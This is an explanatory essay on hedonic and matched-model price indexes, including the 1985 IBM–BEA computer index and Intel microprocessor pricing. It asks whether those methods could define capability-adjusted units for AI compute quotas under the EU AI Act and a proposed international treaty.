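# Quality-adjusted price indexes as a model for capability-adjusted compute quotas

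## Price indexes for changing products, and what a compute quota counts

A price index tracks how the prices of a group of goods change over time, usually with a base year set to 100. Statistical agencies use price indexes to measure inflation and to work out how much an economy produces. To measure production, they divide spending by the index, which removes the price change and leaves a quantity. An index used this way is called a deflator. If spending on computers rises from $10 billion to $12 billion while computer prices fall by a fifth, dividing $12 billion by 0.8 gives $15 billion at the original prices, so the quantity of computers has grown by half.

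That calculation works only if "a computer" means the same thing in both years, and over any long period it does not. Economists correct for this with quality adjustment, which removes the part of a measured price change that is due to the product becoming better or worse.

A government that wanted to cap AI would meet the same difficulty. A compute quota limits the computing power, or "compute", that a state or firm may own or use in a period, and its drafters have to pick a unit, such as chips or arithmetic operations. But chips get faster, and developers keep finding ways to reach a given level of capability with fewer operations. A quota of 10,000 chips would permit far more capable AI in its fifth year than in its first, even if everyone complied and nobody voted to relax it. In both cases, counting items becomes misleading as the items improve. Price statisticians have worked on this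 problem for decades, and their methods might supply a capability-adjusted compute unit, a hypothetical quota unit that would represent the same AI capability in every period.

### Comparing a product with itself

The simplest way to keep quality changes out of a price comparison is to compare only products that have not changed. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Hedonic Models in the Producer Price Index (PPI)* (2011) starts with this method, in which an analyst divides a specific product's current price by its price in an earlier period. A matched-model index is an average of many such ratios. Because each ratio compares a product with itself, quality improvements cannot affect the index.

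The method misses changes that occur when one model replaces another. This hardly matters for flour, but it matters a great deal for computers because much of their improvement arrives in new models. The Bureau gives the example of a desktop that sold for $1,200 in 2004 with 1 gigabyte of memory and a 60-gigabyte hard drive. In 2010, $1,200 could buy a desktop with 8 gigabytes of memory and a 700-gigabyte drive. The two machines do not match, and an analyst who treated them as one product would record no price change over six years.

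When a product changes, the Bureau can ask the producer what the improvement cost to make. In its example, a galvanized nail at $2.00 replaces a plain steel one at $1.25, a 60 percent increase before adjustment. The producer reports that galvanizing adds 50 cents to each nail's cost, so the analyst subtracts that from the new price, compares $1.50 with $1.25, and records a 20 percent increase. The Bureau judged that this approach would not keep up with computers because the technology changes too fast.

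### Hedonic regression

The alternative is to let the market put a value on the improvement. A hedonic regression treats a product as a bundle of characteristics (measurable properties such as speed or memory) and estimates from many prices how much each of them adds. With speed as the only characteristic, a simple version is

ln *p* = *a* + *b* ln(speed) + *d*ₜ

Here *p* is the price of a machine, *a* is a constant, and *b* measures how steeply price rises with speed. The time effect, *d*ₜ, has one value per year. It is zero in the first year and measures how far prices have moved since then, with speed held constant.

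Take four machines:

| Year | Speed | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | $1,000 |
| 1 | 200 | $1,600 |
| 2 | 200 | $1,200 |
| 2 | 400 | $1,920 |

The average price rises from $1,300 to $1,560, or 20 percent. Within each year, doubling the speed multiplies the price by 1.6, so *b* is ln 1.6 / ln 2, about 0.68. Between the years, the price of a machine of speed 200 falls from $1,600 to $1,200. The time effect for year 2 is therefore ln 0.75, about −0.29. This means that the price at constant quality falls by 25 percent, and the average rises only because the machines on sale are faster.

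A matched-model index would show the same 25 percent fall if the two machines of speed 200 were the same model. If the maker had replaced the old model with a new one, the index would have no pair of prices to compare. The regression works without a matched pair, even if the speed-400 machine is the only product in year 2. The year-1 pattern implies that this machine would have cost $2,560 a year earlier, and its year-2 price of $1,920 is 25 percent less.

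A buyer who takes one of each machine spends $2,600 in year 1 and $3,120 in year 2. Using the result as a deflator, we divide the second figure by 0.75 to get $4,160 in year-1 prices, a 60 percent rise in quantity. The number of machines has not changed, while their combined speed has doubled. The deflated figure lies between these two measures because buyers in this market pay only 60 percent more for twice the speed, and a hedonic index values speed at what buyers pay for it. That is reasonable for national accounts but less obviously right for a quota, since what a buyer will pay for a machine and what the machine makes possible can diverge.

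Real regressions have more terms. The Bureau ran one on 2,022 desktop computers and estimated the value of a gigabyte of memory at $25.77. If a maker raises memory from 2.5 to 4 gigabytes and keeps the price at $1,000, the Bureau counts $38.66 of improvement and records a price fall of about 3.9 percent. This model has no time effect, because the characteristics of computers changed so quickly that the Bureau preferred to estimate their values from one period's data and use them to correct the prices that producers reported. Other economists keep the time effect but estimate it over neighboring periods, so that the machines in each regression are roughly comparable.

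The choice of method may matter less than feared. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics lists four academic studies of mainframes and personal computers over different periods, and all of them found quality-adjusted prices falling by 21 to 28 percent a year. Characteristics omitted from the regression are a bigger worry. In the regression for desktops, one company's machines sold for about $805 less than the baseline with every listed characteristic held constant. The Bureau suggests that such gaps may reflect name recognition, loyalty or marketing, but they could equally reflect unmeasured quality.

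### What compute is, and why a fixed amount goes further each year

The basic measure of AI computation is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single piece of arithmetic. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, likens the amount of computation to the distance a car has traveled. A chip's performance, in FLOP per second, corresponds to the car's speed, so a slow chip can complete a large computation if it runs long enough.

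Training compute is the number of operations used to make a model, but there is no agreed standard for which operations to count. Most estimates cover only the final run of "pre-training", in which a model learns from a very large, general body of data. The European Union also counts later fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. Running the finished model for users ("inference") takes far less computation per request than training, but the total across hundreds of millions of users can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude. A limit on training compute does not cover inference.

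More training compute reliably lowers a model's error rate, a pattern that researchers describe with "scaling laws". Those laws assume fixed algorithms and data quality, but both change in practice. Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the computation needed to reach a given level of capability. It comes from better model designs, better training methods and more efficient use of data. By one estimate that the article cites, these improvements have the same effect as doubling the compute budget every nine months.

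So two kinds of progress can weaken a quota. Faster chips allow more operations with the same number of chips, and better algorithms produce more capability from the same number of operations. Both weaken a limit written in chips, but only better algorithms weaken a limit written in FLOP, which is one reason drafters prefer FLOP.

### What existing rules and proposals count

The European Union's AI Act already attaches legal consequences to a FLOP count. Under the AI Act Service Desk's text of *Article 51*, a general-purpose model is classed as having "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Developers may exceed this threshold, but they must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains, and may argue that their model exceptionally poses no such risk. The Act's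 rules on AI models became enforceable on August 2, 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026).

Article 51(3) requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary for it to "reflect the state of the art", and gives algorithmic improvements and increased hardware efficiency as examples of reasons to do so. It does not say whether the threshold should rise or fall. The threshold should fall if the aim is to catch every model above a fixed level of capability, because better algorithms let a smaller training run reach that level. It should rise if the aim is to catch only the few models at the frontier, because cheaper hardware lets many more developers cross the existing threshold. Article 51(3) does not specify what to hold constant, which a price statistician has to decide before computing an index.

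Much of the political pressure has been to raise the threshold. France and Germany wanted it higher to ease the burden on local firms (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). The following spring, Bertuzzi (2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI Act*) wrote that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models would soon pass the threshold. The consolidated text of July 27, 2026 still sets it at 10^25 FLOP. A similar dispute has begun in the United States, where David Sacks, the former Trump administration adviser, complained that a proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP is about 100 times below the leading models and would burden smaller developers (EconoTimes, 2026, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*).

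The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to halt work on superintelligent AI, has proposed a much stricter design. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) offers a full draft of a treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require advance approval from inspectors for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. Any cluster of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of capacity would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, which the draft sets at 990 trillion operations per second in a standard 16-bit number format.

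The hardware threshold limits how much training an undeclared cluster can do. Under realistic but optimistic assumptions, sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so an undeclared cluster could reach the monitored band but hardly the banned one. Scher and colleagues add that 16 such chips cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would not affect hobbyists. They also say that clusters smaller than 100 chips may already be quite difficult to find.

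In *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute says it would rather limit capability directly than count FLOP. But nobody knows what a model can do until after it is trained, and by then it may be too late. Developers can estimate FLOP before a run starts, and outsiders can verify it by monitoring chips. FLOP also tracks capability, though only roughly, because a smaller run with good data and algorithms can beat a larger run with bad ones. The institute admits that nobody knows how much computation superintelligence would take, so it set the ban's threshold somewhat below the training compute of near-frontier 2025 models such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

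Part of that margin is an allowance for algorithmic progress, since MIRI imagines the treaty taking effect only after a year or two. The allowance looks small. MIRI cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a permitted run of 10^24 FLOP would match DeepSeek-R1 after about 15 months, and MIRI thinks the recent trend is much faster.

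Once the treaty is in force, the draft restricts research into better algorithms and allows runs in the monitored band to use only techniques on an approved list. In a statistician's terms, these rules are meant to stop quality from changing so that nobody has to measure the change. In case that fails, the head of the treaty's technical body can change the thresholds immediately if delay would pose a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, approves it.

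Even this draft caps only the size of a single run and sets which clusters must be monitored. It doesn't limit a country's total compute, so it is not mainly a quota. The closest provision is a clause that would let the Executive Council limit the yearly production of AI chips while allowing for the replacement of aging ones. The clause doesn't specify a unit, and if the limit were a count of chips, capacity would grow each time a faster chip replaced an old one.

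No compute quota appears to be in force anywhere as of December 2026. The European threshold triggers duties, and Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. American export controls rate chips by a formula called total processing performance, but they govern what a seller may ship rather than what an owner may run. The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, have been discussing other things. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that their September summit produced a channel for AI-related incidents and a plan for further dialogue. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) covers a November understanding about weapons. In the United States, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation to slow frontier development, but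 Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, calls the proposal an "early outline" and opposes a pause.

### The chip, the training run and the finished model

Anyone adjusting a quota for quality must first specify which thing's quality they mean. For example, a laboratory might replace 1,000 chips with 1,000 new ones that are twice as fast, while algorithmic progress cuts the computation needed for a given capability to a third of its previous level.

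Adjusting for the quality of the chip would show a doubling. H100-equivalents are already a very simple adjustment of this kind, with speed as the only characteristic. The formula counts a chip of twice the speed as exactly two chips, whereas the buyers in the earlier example paid 60 percent more for twice the speed. It also leaves out memory, which Scher and colleagues consider important for training, but less so than speed.

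Adjusting the training run would give a sixfold increase if the new chips run for as long as the old ones did. The adjusted quantity is usually called effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by an estimate of algorithmic progress since a base year. Inspectors could still apply this adjustment before a run begins, but only if they agreed on the estimate. The estimate also describes the whole field, and a particular laboratory may be well ahead of it or behind.

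A finished model's capability can't be calculated by such a multiplication, so someone has to test the model. Capability does not rise smoothly with computation. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recounts that early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and that performance then jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring rather than from the models. Either way, a sixfold increase in effective compute might change performance little on one task and a great deal on another. A unit that measured the finished model's capability would come closest to what a quota is meant to control, but nobody could measure it until the model existed.

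## The IBM and Bureau of Economic Analysis computer price index of 1985

For more than two decades, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) recorded the price of computers as constant in the US national accounts because it had no acceptable price index for them. As Wasshausen and Moulton explain in *The Role of Hedonic Methods in Measuring Real GDP*, it divided spending on computers by an index that equaled 1 in every year. If a firm replaced a million-dollar computer with one that was ten times as fast at the same price, the accounts showed it buying the same quantity of computer as before.

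The constant price did little harm while computers were rare. Americans bought 150 machines in 1955, for $63 million, according to *Computer Processors and Peripherals* (Gordon, 1990). By 1984 they were buying more than two million a year, most of them small, for $22.3 billion. Skepticism about the constant price grew as computers became cheaper and more capable, according to *A Note on the Impact of Hedonics and Computers on Real GDP* (Landefeld and Grimm, 2000).

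In December 1985 BEA switched to a hedonic computer price index it had developed with IBM. It also lowered its estimate of economy-wide inflation between the third quarters of 1982 and 1985 from 4.1 to 3.8 percent a year. The January 1986 issue of its *Survey of Current Business* attributes this revision mainly to computers.

Much of the data and expertise BEA needed for the new index belonged to IBM, a computer maker. The drafters of a compute quota would be in a similar position.

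### From cars to mainframes

The method was almost fifty years old by 1985. Andrew Court, who worked at General Motors, coined the term "hedonic" in the late 1930s while developing price measures for cars. He thought average list prices missed the "welfare and happiness" that better cars brought, so he related prices to characteristics such as power, speed and interior room. Zvi Griliches applied the method to cars again in 1961, in a study for an official review of federal price statistics. Wasshausen and Moulton credit him with persuading economists that a fringe technique could handle quality problems they had considered intractable.

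Gregory Chow applied hedonic methods to computers in 1967 and estimated that quality-adjusted mainframe prices had fallen by 21 percent a year between 1960 and 1965. BEA nevertheless held computer prices constant in its accounts for another 18 years, perhaps partly because hedonic methods long looked like ad hoc corrections with no basis in price index theory. Jack Triplett, whose article introduced the new index to BEA's readers, says an explicit theory emerged in the decade before 1985. However, the accounts already used one hedonic index, for new houses.

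### How IBM's economists built the index

Rosanne Cole and five colleagues in IBM's economics department first decided what product to price. Customers wanted a working computer system, but by the 1970s most bought processors, disk drives and other components separately. The team therefore priced each component, or "box", on its own. This made the characteristics easier to measure but left out properties of the whole system, such as reliability and ease of use, so the team expected the index to understate progress.

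They then chose characteristics that mattered to users and also took resources to produce:

| Equipment | Characteristics | Models in sample |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | Speed, main memory | 67 |
| Disk drives | Storage capacity, speed of data transfer | 30 |
| Printers | Speed, resolution, number of fonts | 480 |
| Displays | Screen capacity, resolution, colors, function keys | 772 |

BEA added a fifth type, tape drives, using a separate IBM regression.

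Processor speed was the hardest characteristic to measure. Earlier studies had often used the time a machine took to execute one instruction, such as an addition. Cole and colleagues used millions of instructions per second, weighting each instruction by how often it occurs in a typical mix of jobs. These ratings were still not comparable across designs, because one processor might need more instructions than another to do the same work. The remedy was to multiply a processor's rating by *N*₁/*N*₂, where *N*₁ is the number of instructions a reference machine needs for the job mix and *N*₂ is the number this processor needs. A processor that executes 10 million instructions per second but needs twice as many instructions as the reference machine is rated at 5 million.

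Like the IBM correction, effective compute counts operations by the work they accomplish, so a developer who needs fewer of them gets credit. But the IBM correction depends on a job mix that represents what customers do, and Cole and colleagues admitted that a truly representative mix was hard to define. They could get consistent ratings only for IBM processors and compatible machines from other firms. An AI unit would need a representative set of tasks for systems that differ much more from one another.

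The third step was the regression. For processors, the preferred version gave

ln *p* = *a* + 0.78 ln(speed) + 0.22 ln(memory) + *d*

where *d* depends on the year and on the generation of technology inside the machine. Doubling the speed raises the price by about 72 percent, and doubling the memory raises it by about 16 percent. Doubling both doubles the price, because the two coefficients add up to one.

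A standard hedonic regression has one time effect per year, which implies that machines with the same characteristics sell at the same price in a given year. Cole and colleagues thought this was wrong for a market in which new technology kept arriving before prices had settled. They sorted processors into eight classes, mostly by the density of their memory chips, and let each class have its own price level in each year. In 1975, a processor with 2-kilobit memory chips cost 69 percent more than one with the same speed and memory capacity that used the new 4-kilobit chips. Older machines then fell in price until they matched the new ones or left the market. A matched-model index records the falling prices of older machines but not the saving available to a buyer who switches to a new one.

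### Pricing a machine that did not exist

The last step was to turn the regression into an index. BEA's base year was 1982, so for each model sold in 1984, say, it needed the price of that model in 1982. Many of the models had not existed then. Cole and colleagues used the actual 1982 price where there was one and estimated the others from the regression, a procedure known as hedonic imputation. The result is a "composite" index:

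*I* = Σ*p*ₜ*q*ₜ / (Σ*p*₀*q*ₜ + Σ*p̂*₀*q*ₜ)

The numerator is what buyers spent in year *t*, and the denominator is what the same machines would have cost in the base year. The first sum in the denominator covers models sold in both years, and the second covers models whose base-year price, *p̂*₀, comes from the regression.

Suppose buyers purchase ten each of two processors in 1984. The old model cost $1 million in 1982 and now costs $900,000. The new model costs $1.2 million and has twice the speed and memory. The regression estimate of its 1982 price is $2 million. Buyers spend $21 million on machines that would have cost $30 million in 1982, so the index is 70. A matched-model index would exclude the new processor and be 90.

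The same formula can be applied backward to estimate what models from 1977 that were discontinued by 1982 would have sold for in 1982. Because several price levels could exist at once, Cole and colleagues based their estimates on the technology used in most of the models shipped in 1982.

They also calculated two other hedonic indexes. One came directly from the time effects and gave every model equal weight, regardless of sales. The other tracked the estimated prices of the characteristics. In the March 1986 issue of the *Survey of Current Business*, David Cartwright of BEA explains why the agency chose the composite index. Comparing identical models holds everything constant, including properties that nobody has measured, whereas a regression holds constant only the characteristics it includes, so the composite index uses the regression only to estimate missing prices.

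BEA then combined the five types of equipment, weighting them by the shipments of American manufacturers. With 1982 set to 100, its new computer deflator was 408.1 in 1972 and 68.5 in 1984, a fall of about 14 percent a year. BEA now counted a dollar spent in 1984 as buying about six times as much computer as a dollar spent in 1972, whereas its old convention had treated the two as equal.

### How much the method mattered

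These are the average annual price changes from 1972 to 1984 that Cole and colleagues found:

| Equipment | Matched-model index | Composite index |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | −8.5% | −17.8% |
| Disk drives | −6.9% | −12.6% |
| Printers | −3.5% | −13.7% |
| Displays | −1.3% | −7.3% |

The composite and matched-model indexes differed most when new technology arrived. In 1978 the composite index for processors fell by 49 percent and the matched-model index by 20 percent. Between 1982 and 1984, when no new processor technology appeared, the matched-model index fell slightly more than the composite index. Over those two years the composite index for printers fell by 73 percent and the matched-model index by only 10 percent, because the matched-model index left out many cheap new printers, most of them imported.

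Later work suggests that thin data caused much of the trouble. Landefeld and Grimm cite a study of desktop computers from late 1994 to late 1998 that used quarterly prices and up-to-date sales weights. Its matched-model index fell by 30.6 percent a year and its hedonic index by 31.0 percent. Frequent observations let the researchers see old models being marked down as new ones arrived. Cole and colleagues had to use annual list prices, which hide most of those markdowns.

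Gordon tested the BEA index against two other data sets and extended the record back to 1951. He found that prices fell by 21.8 percent a year between 1951 and 1984, so a given amount of performance cost more than 1,300 times as much in 1951 as in 1984. The 1951 figure rests on one machine, the UNIVAC I, and starting in 1954 instead reduces the rate to 19.4 percent. Gordon also pointed out that the BEA index left out minicomputers and personal computers while the market was moving toward them. Mainframes' share of the value of purchases fell from 97 percent in 1969 to 46 percent in 1984.

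Personal computers got cheaper at least as fast. *Price Indexes for Microcomputers* (Berndt and Griliches 1993) collected earlier estimates of the price decline from 1982 to 1987, which ranged from about 20 to 30 percent a year after adjusting for general inflation. The slowest decline was in BEA's own personal computer index, a matched-model index that the agency adjusted by judgment. Berndt and Griliches's own estimates, from data for 1982 to 1988, showed declines of 23 to 25 percent a year, according to Landefeld and Grimm.

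All of these studies found a steep fall in prices, but the rate has varied too much for a treaty to safely fix it in advance. Wasshausen and Moulton report that the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) computer price index fell by an average of 16.9 percent a year from 1959 to 2005, but by only 11.1 percent a year from 2001 to 2005. More recently, BEA's *Private fixed investment, chained price index* for computers rose by 5 percent between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026.

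### Using a manufacturer's data

IBM helped produce an index that covered its own machines, which raises a question that would also arise with AI companies. Its economists chose the characteristics, ran the regressions, and took the prices of IBM machines from the company's sales manuals. These were list prices for a single unit, but discounts were common, so changes in discounting could bias the index. The index covered equipment that made up about 44 percent of the value of computer shipments in 1984.

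BEA could check part of IBM's research against its own, which covered 187 processors from 17 manufacturers, compared with IBM's 67 from four. BEA's regression gave a coefficient of 0.76 for speed, almost the same as IBM's 0.78, and 0.12 for memory, about half of IBM's 0.22. Cartwright calls the results similar and takes them as a sign that IBM's sample was representative. That reading is fair for speed but generous for memory. The comparison is imperfect, though, because BEA's regression lacked IBM's technology classes and its measure of speed may not have been comparable across manufacturers.

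IBM had no obvious reason to favor a particular result, but a company subject to a compute quota would benefit from a unit that understated the company's progress, because it could then run more computation. An outside body would need its own sample, and probably a better one than BEA had.

### Production cost or value to the user

Economists also disagreed about what a quality adjustment should measure, which even perfect data would not have settled. Edward Denison, known for his studies of the sources of economic growth, argued that the accounts should measure capital by what it costs to produce. On this view, a new computer that takes the same resources to build as an old one is the same amount of capital, however fast it runs, and the benefit of the extra speed appears as higher productivity in the firms that use it. Griliches argued that capital should be measured by its value to the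 user, so a faster computer counts as more capital if buyers would pay more for it, whether or not it cost more to make.

The choice matters most for computers because so much of their improvement came from better technology rather than extra resources. An index built on Denison's principle would have recorded much less growth in the quantity of computers than BEA's.

The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics usually valued quality improvements by their production cost, as with the galvanized nail in the previous section. One aim of the agency's pilot study of computer prices, begun in 1987, was to exclude the cost of improvements from reported prices (Sinclair and Catron, 1990, *An experimental price index for the computer industry*). Wasshausen and Moulton see a drawback in asking producers what an improvement cost, because the answer may not reflect what customers think the improvement is worth.

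Triplett argued that the two standards often coincide because, in a competitive market, a characteristic's price reflects both its marginal value to buyers and the cost of supplying it. The standards differ for a smog-control device, which the law requires on cars. The device takes resources to make but provides no transportation, so it belongs in a measure of what car factories produce but not in a measure of the transportation that a firm's vehicles can provide. The right standard therefore depends on how the index is used.

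Production cost is the wrong standard for a compute quota. If a new chip were twice as fast as an old one but cost the same to make, a cost-based quota would count the two equally, so the quota would loosen with every such improvement. If a treaty required tamper-resistant monitoring hardware in every AI chip, the chips would cost more to make without becoming more capable, and a cost-based quota would count the added hardware as additional compute.

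User value is closer to what a quota should limit, but only if the right characteristics are used to measure it. Triplett warns of a refrigerator study in which the number of ice-cube trays was among the best predictors of price. Better refrigerators happened to come with more trays, so the regression gave a tray a value far above its price in a shop. Such a proxy works only until its relation to the real characteristic changes. Refrigerator makers had little reason to add trays to influence a price index, but chip designers would have a strong incentive to improve whatever a quota did not count.

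### What a hedonic coefficient reveals

Even if the characteristics are right, the coefficient on speed measures only the value of a small increase in speed, as Sherwin Rosen's 1974 theory of hedonic prices explains. In Rosen's model, buyers with different needs and sellers with different costs meet in a competitive market, and the hedonic curve connects the prices they agree on for different machines. Its slope at any point gives both the value of a little more speed to the buyers who chose that machine and the cost of a little more speed to the firm that made it. The slope does not show what those buyers would pay for a much faster machine, or what buyers of other machines would pay for this one.

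In the previous section's four-machine example, going from speed 100 to speed 200 cost $6.00 per unit of speed in year 1. On the same curve, going from 200 to 400 would have cost $4.80 per unit. Neither figure is the single value of speed, because different customers paid them.

Ariel Pakes went further in a 2003 article on personal computers. Where a few firms sell differentiated products, each product's price equals its marginal cost plus a markup that depends on how much competition the product faces. Hedonic coefficients reflect both cost and markup, so they can change from one year to the next because a rival has entered the market, even if costs and tastes stay the same. They can even have the "wrong" sign, so a desirable feature appears to lower the price.

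This is a smaller problem for BEA's index than for a quota. To impute a missing price, the regression only has to predict what a machine would have sold for, without explaining why. A quota needs more than a price prediction. If its drafters took the relative weights of speed and memory from chip prices, a dominant seller could alter those weights by changing its markups. Every owner's count of compute would then change even though no chip had become faster.

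Wasshausen and Moulton point out that a regression also cannot account for an important new characteristic until someone notices it and adds it to the equation.

### The same machines in different national accounts

Other countries faced the same problem and solved it in different ways or not at all. Andrew Wyckoff in 1995 and Paul Schreyer in 2002, both economists at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, examined how differences between national computer price indexes distort comparisons of growth and productivity. Countries bought largely the same machines on a world market, so large differences between their indexes had to come mainly from how statisticians measured prices.

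The two American methods can give very different results. Suppose two countries spent the same amount on the same processors in 1972, and again in 1984. The country using the matched-model index of Cole and colleagues would report that the quantity of processors it bought was 2.9 times as large in 1984 as in 1972. The country using their composite index would report that it was 10.6 times as large.

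Researchers who wanted comparable figures therefore replaced the national indexes with a "harmonised deflator". The version associated with Schreyer assumes that the ratio of computer prices to other equipment prices changes at the same rate in every country as in the United States. Suppose that in one year American computer prices fall by 20 percent and other American equipment prices rise by 2 percent. In a country where other equipment prices rise by 5 percent, the harmonised computer price falls by about 18 percent, since 1.05 × 0.80 / 1.02 is about 0.82.

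This gives every country the same method but assumes away any real differences between them, such as in the mix of machines they buy or the markups they pay. In the United States, BEA had similarly assumed that businesses, governments and foreign customers all bought the same mix of equipment. By 1991 it had created a separate index for imported computers, according to Strassner and Wasshausen (2021), in *BEA Deflators for Information and Communications Technology Goods and Services*.

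Wasshausen and Moulton report that several countries went further and regularly use BEA's computer price indexes in their own national accounts. So states will sometimes accept a unit that another state calculates, but these countries did so voluntarily, and little depended on it. Landefeld and Grimm note that for a country that imports most of its computers, a faster fall in computer prices may hardly change measured GDP, because it raises the quantities of both investment and imports, and imports are subtracted in calculating GDP.

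A quota has no such offset, because the treaty counts the machines themselves. If each state kept its own index, each would have a reason to choose one that showed little improvement. In the two-country example, the country with the matched-model index would report only about 27 percent as many units as the other for identical hardware. The parties would therefore need a single index, and would have to agree on the sample of machines, the job mix and the regression before anyone knew whom the results would favor.

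They would also need a rule for corrections. In March 1986, three months after introducing its new index, BEA reported that it had mishandled some categories of imports and exports. The mistake had left $5.4 billion out of its estimate of business purchases of computers in 1984, or $7.9 billion at 1982 prices, because the deflator enlarged the error along with the rest of the estimate. BEA only had to publish the correction. If a treaty body made a similar correction, a state that had stayed within its quota on the original figures could learn that it had been in breach for two years.

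## Microprocessor prices and the choice of what to measure

A price index that starts out accurate can become inaccurate if the characteristic used to represent quality stops tracking performance, or if a manufacturer's list prices stop responding to the market. Both happened in the mid-2000s with microprocessors, the chips that run a computer's programs. The economists who tried to correct the official American index all studied Intel's desktop chips, but their estimates of how fast prices fell between 2009 and 2013 ranged from 9 to 45 percent a year.

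### Clock speed and performance

A processor works in steps timed by an internal clock. Clock speed, the number of cycles per second, is easy to look up, and for years it was an adequate measure of quality. Smaller transistors let chip makers raise clock speed with each generation, which made programs run faster.

But performance also depends on how much work a chip does in each cycle. *Quality-Adjusting Computer Prices in the Producer Price Index*, an overview by the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), notes that one processor can significantly outperform another with the same clock speed. The agency's regression for desktop computers in June 1999 shows that buyers took this into account. An extra megahertz added $3.53 to a computer's price, but a computer with Intel's cheaper Celeron processor sold for $278 less than one with a Pentium II of the same clock speed, a difference equal to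 the price of about 79 megahertz. BLS accounted for this difference by giving the Celeron its own term in the regression.

Clock speeds stopped rising after 2004 because faster chips produced more heat than computers could easily remove. Intel, the dominant maker, began putting several processing units, or "cores", on each chip and improved their design. *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2017) measures performance with tests from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a nonprofit that times computers on standard tasks. The average score of Intel's new desktop chips rose by about 41 percent a year from 2000 to 2004, and by 29 percent a year from 2004 to 2013 on a version of the test in which multiple cores raise the score.

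At that rate, performance grew roughly tenfold in nine years. A quota written in gigahertz would have reflected almost none of that growth. Flamm (2021) reports in *Measuring Moore's Law* that Intel dropped clock speed as its main marketing label in mid-2004.

### List prices that stopped moving

The BLS producer price index (PPI) tracks the prices that American producers receive. For microprocessors it was a matched-model index. This worked well as long as Intel cut the prices of its old chips whenever better ones came out, because those cuts showed how much the market valued the improvement.

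Intel's cuts to the list prices of its existing desktop chips then became less common. Byrne and colleagues found that Intel lowered the price within four quarters of release for every desktop chip it introduced in 2000 and 2001, about 60 percent of those it introduced between 2004 and 2009, and about 20 percent of those from 2010 to 2012.

If no existing chip changes price, a matched-model index stays flat however good the new chips are. *Hedonic Price Indexes under Static Pricing* (Adams and Sawyer, 2024) gives the example of Intel's i5-6400, introduced in 2015 at $182. Its 2017 replacement, the i5-7400, had the same price but a base clock speed of 3.0 gigahertz instead of 2.7.

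Nobody outside Intel knows why the list prices stopped changing. Intel may have decided to earn more from its older models, or it may have given large customers unlisted discounts. Byrne and colleagues cite a report that Intel paid Dell $4.3 billion in rebates between 2003 and 2007, so such discounts are at least plausible.

The index had suffered from poor data before. Holdway (2001), in *An Alternative Methodology*, reports that before 1997 BLS could not get prices directly for about 85 percent of the computer processor market, partly because of non-response. Its microprocessor index fell 2.9 percent a year between 1984 and 1996, while a Bureau of Economic Analysis researcher using purchased price data found a fall of 35.3 percent a year. BLS then began taking prices from trade publications. Statisticians can correct an index this way, but a treaty body that had relied on voluntary reports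 would have enforced the wrong limit for over a decade.

### An index based on performance scores

Byrne and colleagues tried to solve both problems. They collected Intel's list prices for trays of 1,000 desktop chips from 1999 to 2013 and found SPEC scores for 177 models, just over half of the total. For each pair of neighboring years they then estimated

ln *p* = *a* + *b* ln(SPEC score) + *d*

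where *d* is the time effect. Between 2010 and 2011, for example, it was −1.03, which means that prices at constant performance fell by about 64 percent. Multiplying the yearly changes together gave the index.

Byrne and colleagues' preferred version uses only the prices from a chip's first four quarters on sale. If Intel was secretly discounting its older chips, this leaves out the least reliable prices. If buyers really paid the list prices, older chips had become a bad deal and presumably sold poorly. Byrne and colleagues had no sales figures for individual models, so a regression on all the prices would have given these chips the same weight as popular ones.

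The average annual price changes came out as follows:

| Index | 2000–2004 | 2004–2009 | 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPEC scores, early prices (preferred) | −42% | −46% | −42% |
| SPEC scores, all prices | −40% | −42% | −27% |
| Chip characteristics, early prices | −41% | −18% | −14% |
| Official PPI | −48% | −26% | −6% |

The methods roughly agreed while Intel was still cutting prices and raising clock speeds, but then diverged. Over the four years to 2013, one index fell 42 percent a year, which takes a $100 chip to about $11, while another fell 6 percent a year, which takes it to $78. Deflating 2013 spending by the first index therefore gives nearly seven times as many constant-quality chips as deflating it by the second.

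The regression in the third row replaced the performance score with clock speed and six other chip characteristics, such as the number of cores and the amount of fast on-chip memory, or "cache". It implied that quality did not improve between 2010 and 2013. Byrne and colleagues noticed that its estimate of quality followed much the same path as clock speed, and concluded that the regression was missing real gains in performance.

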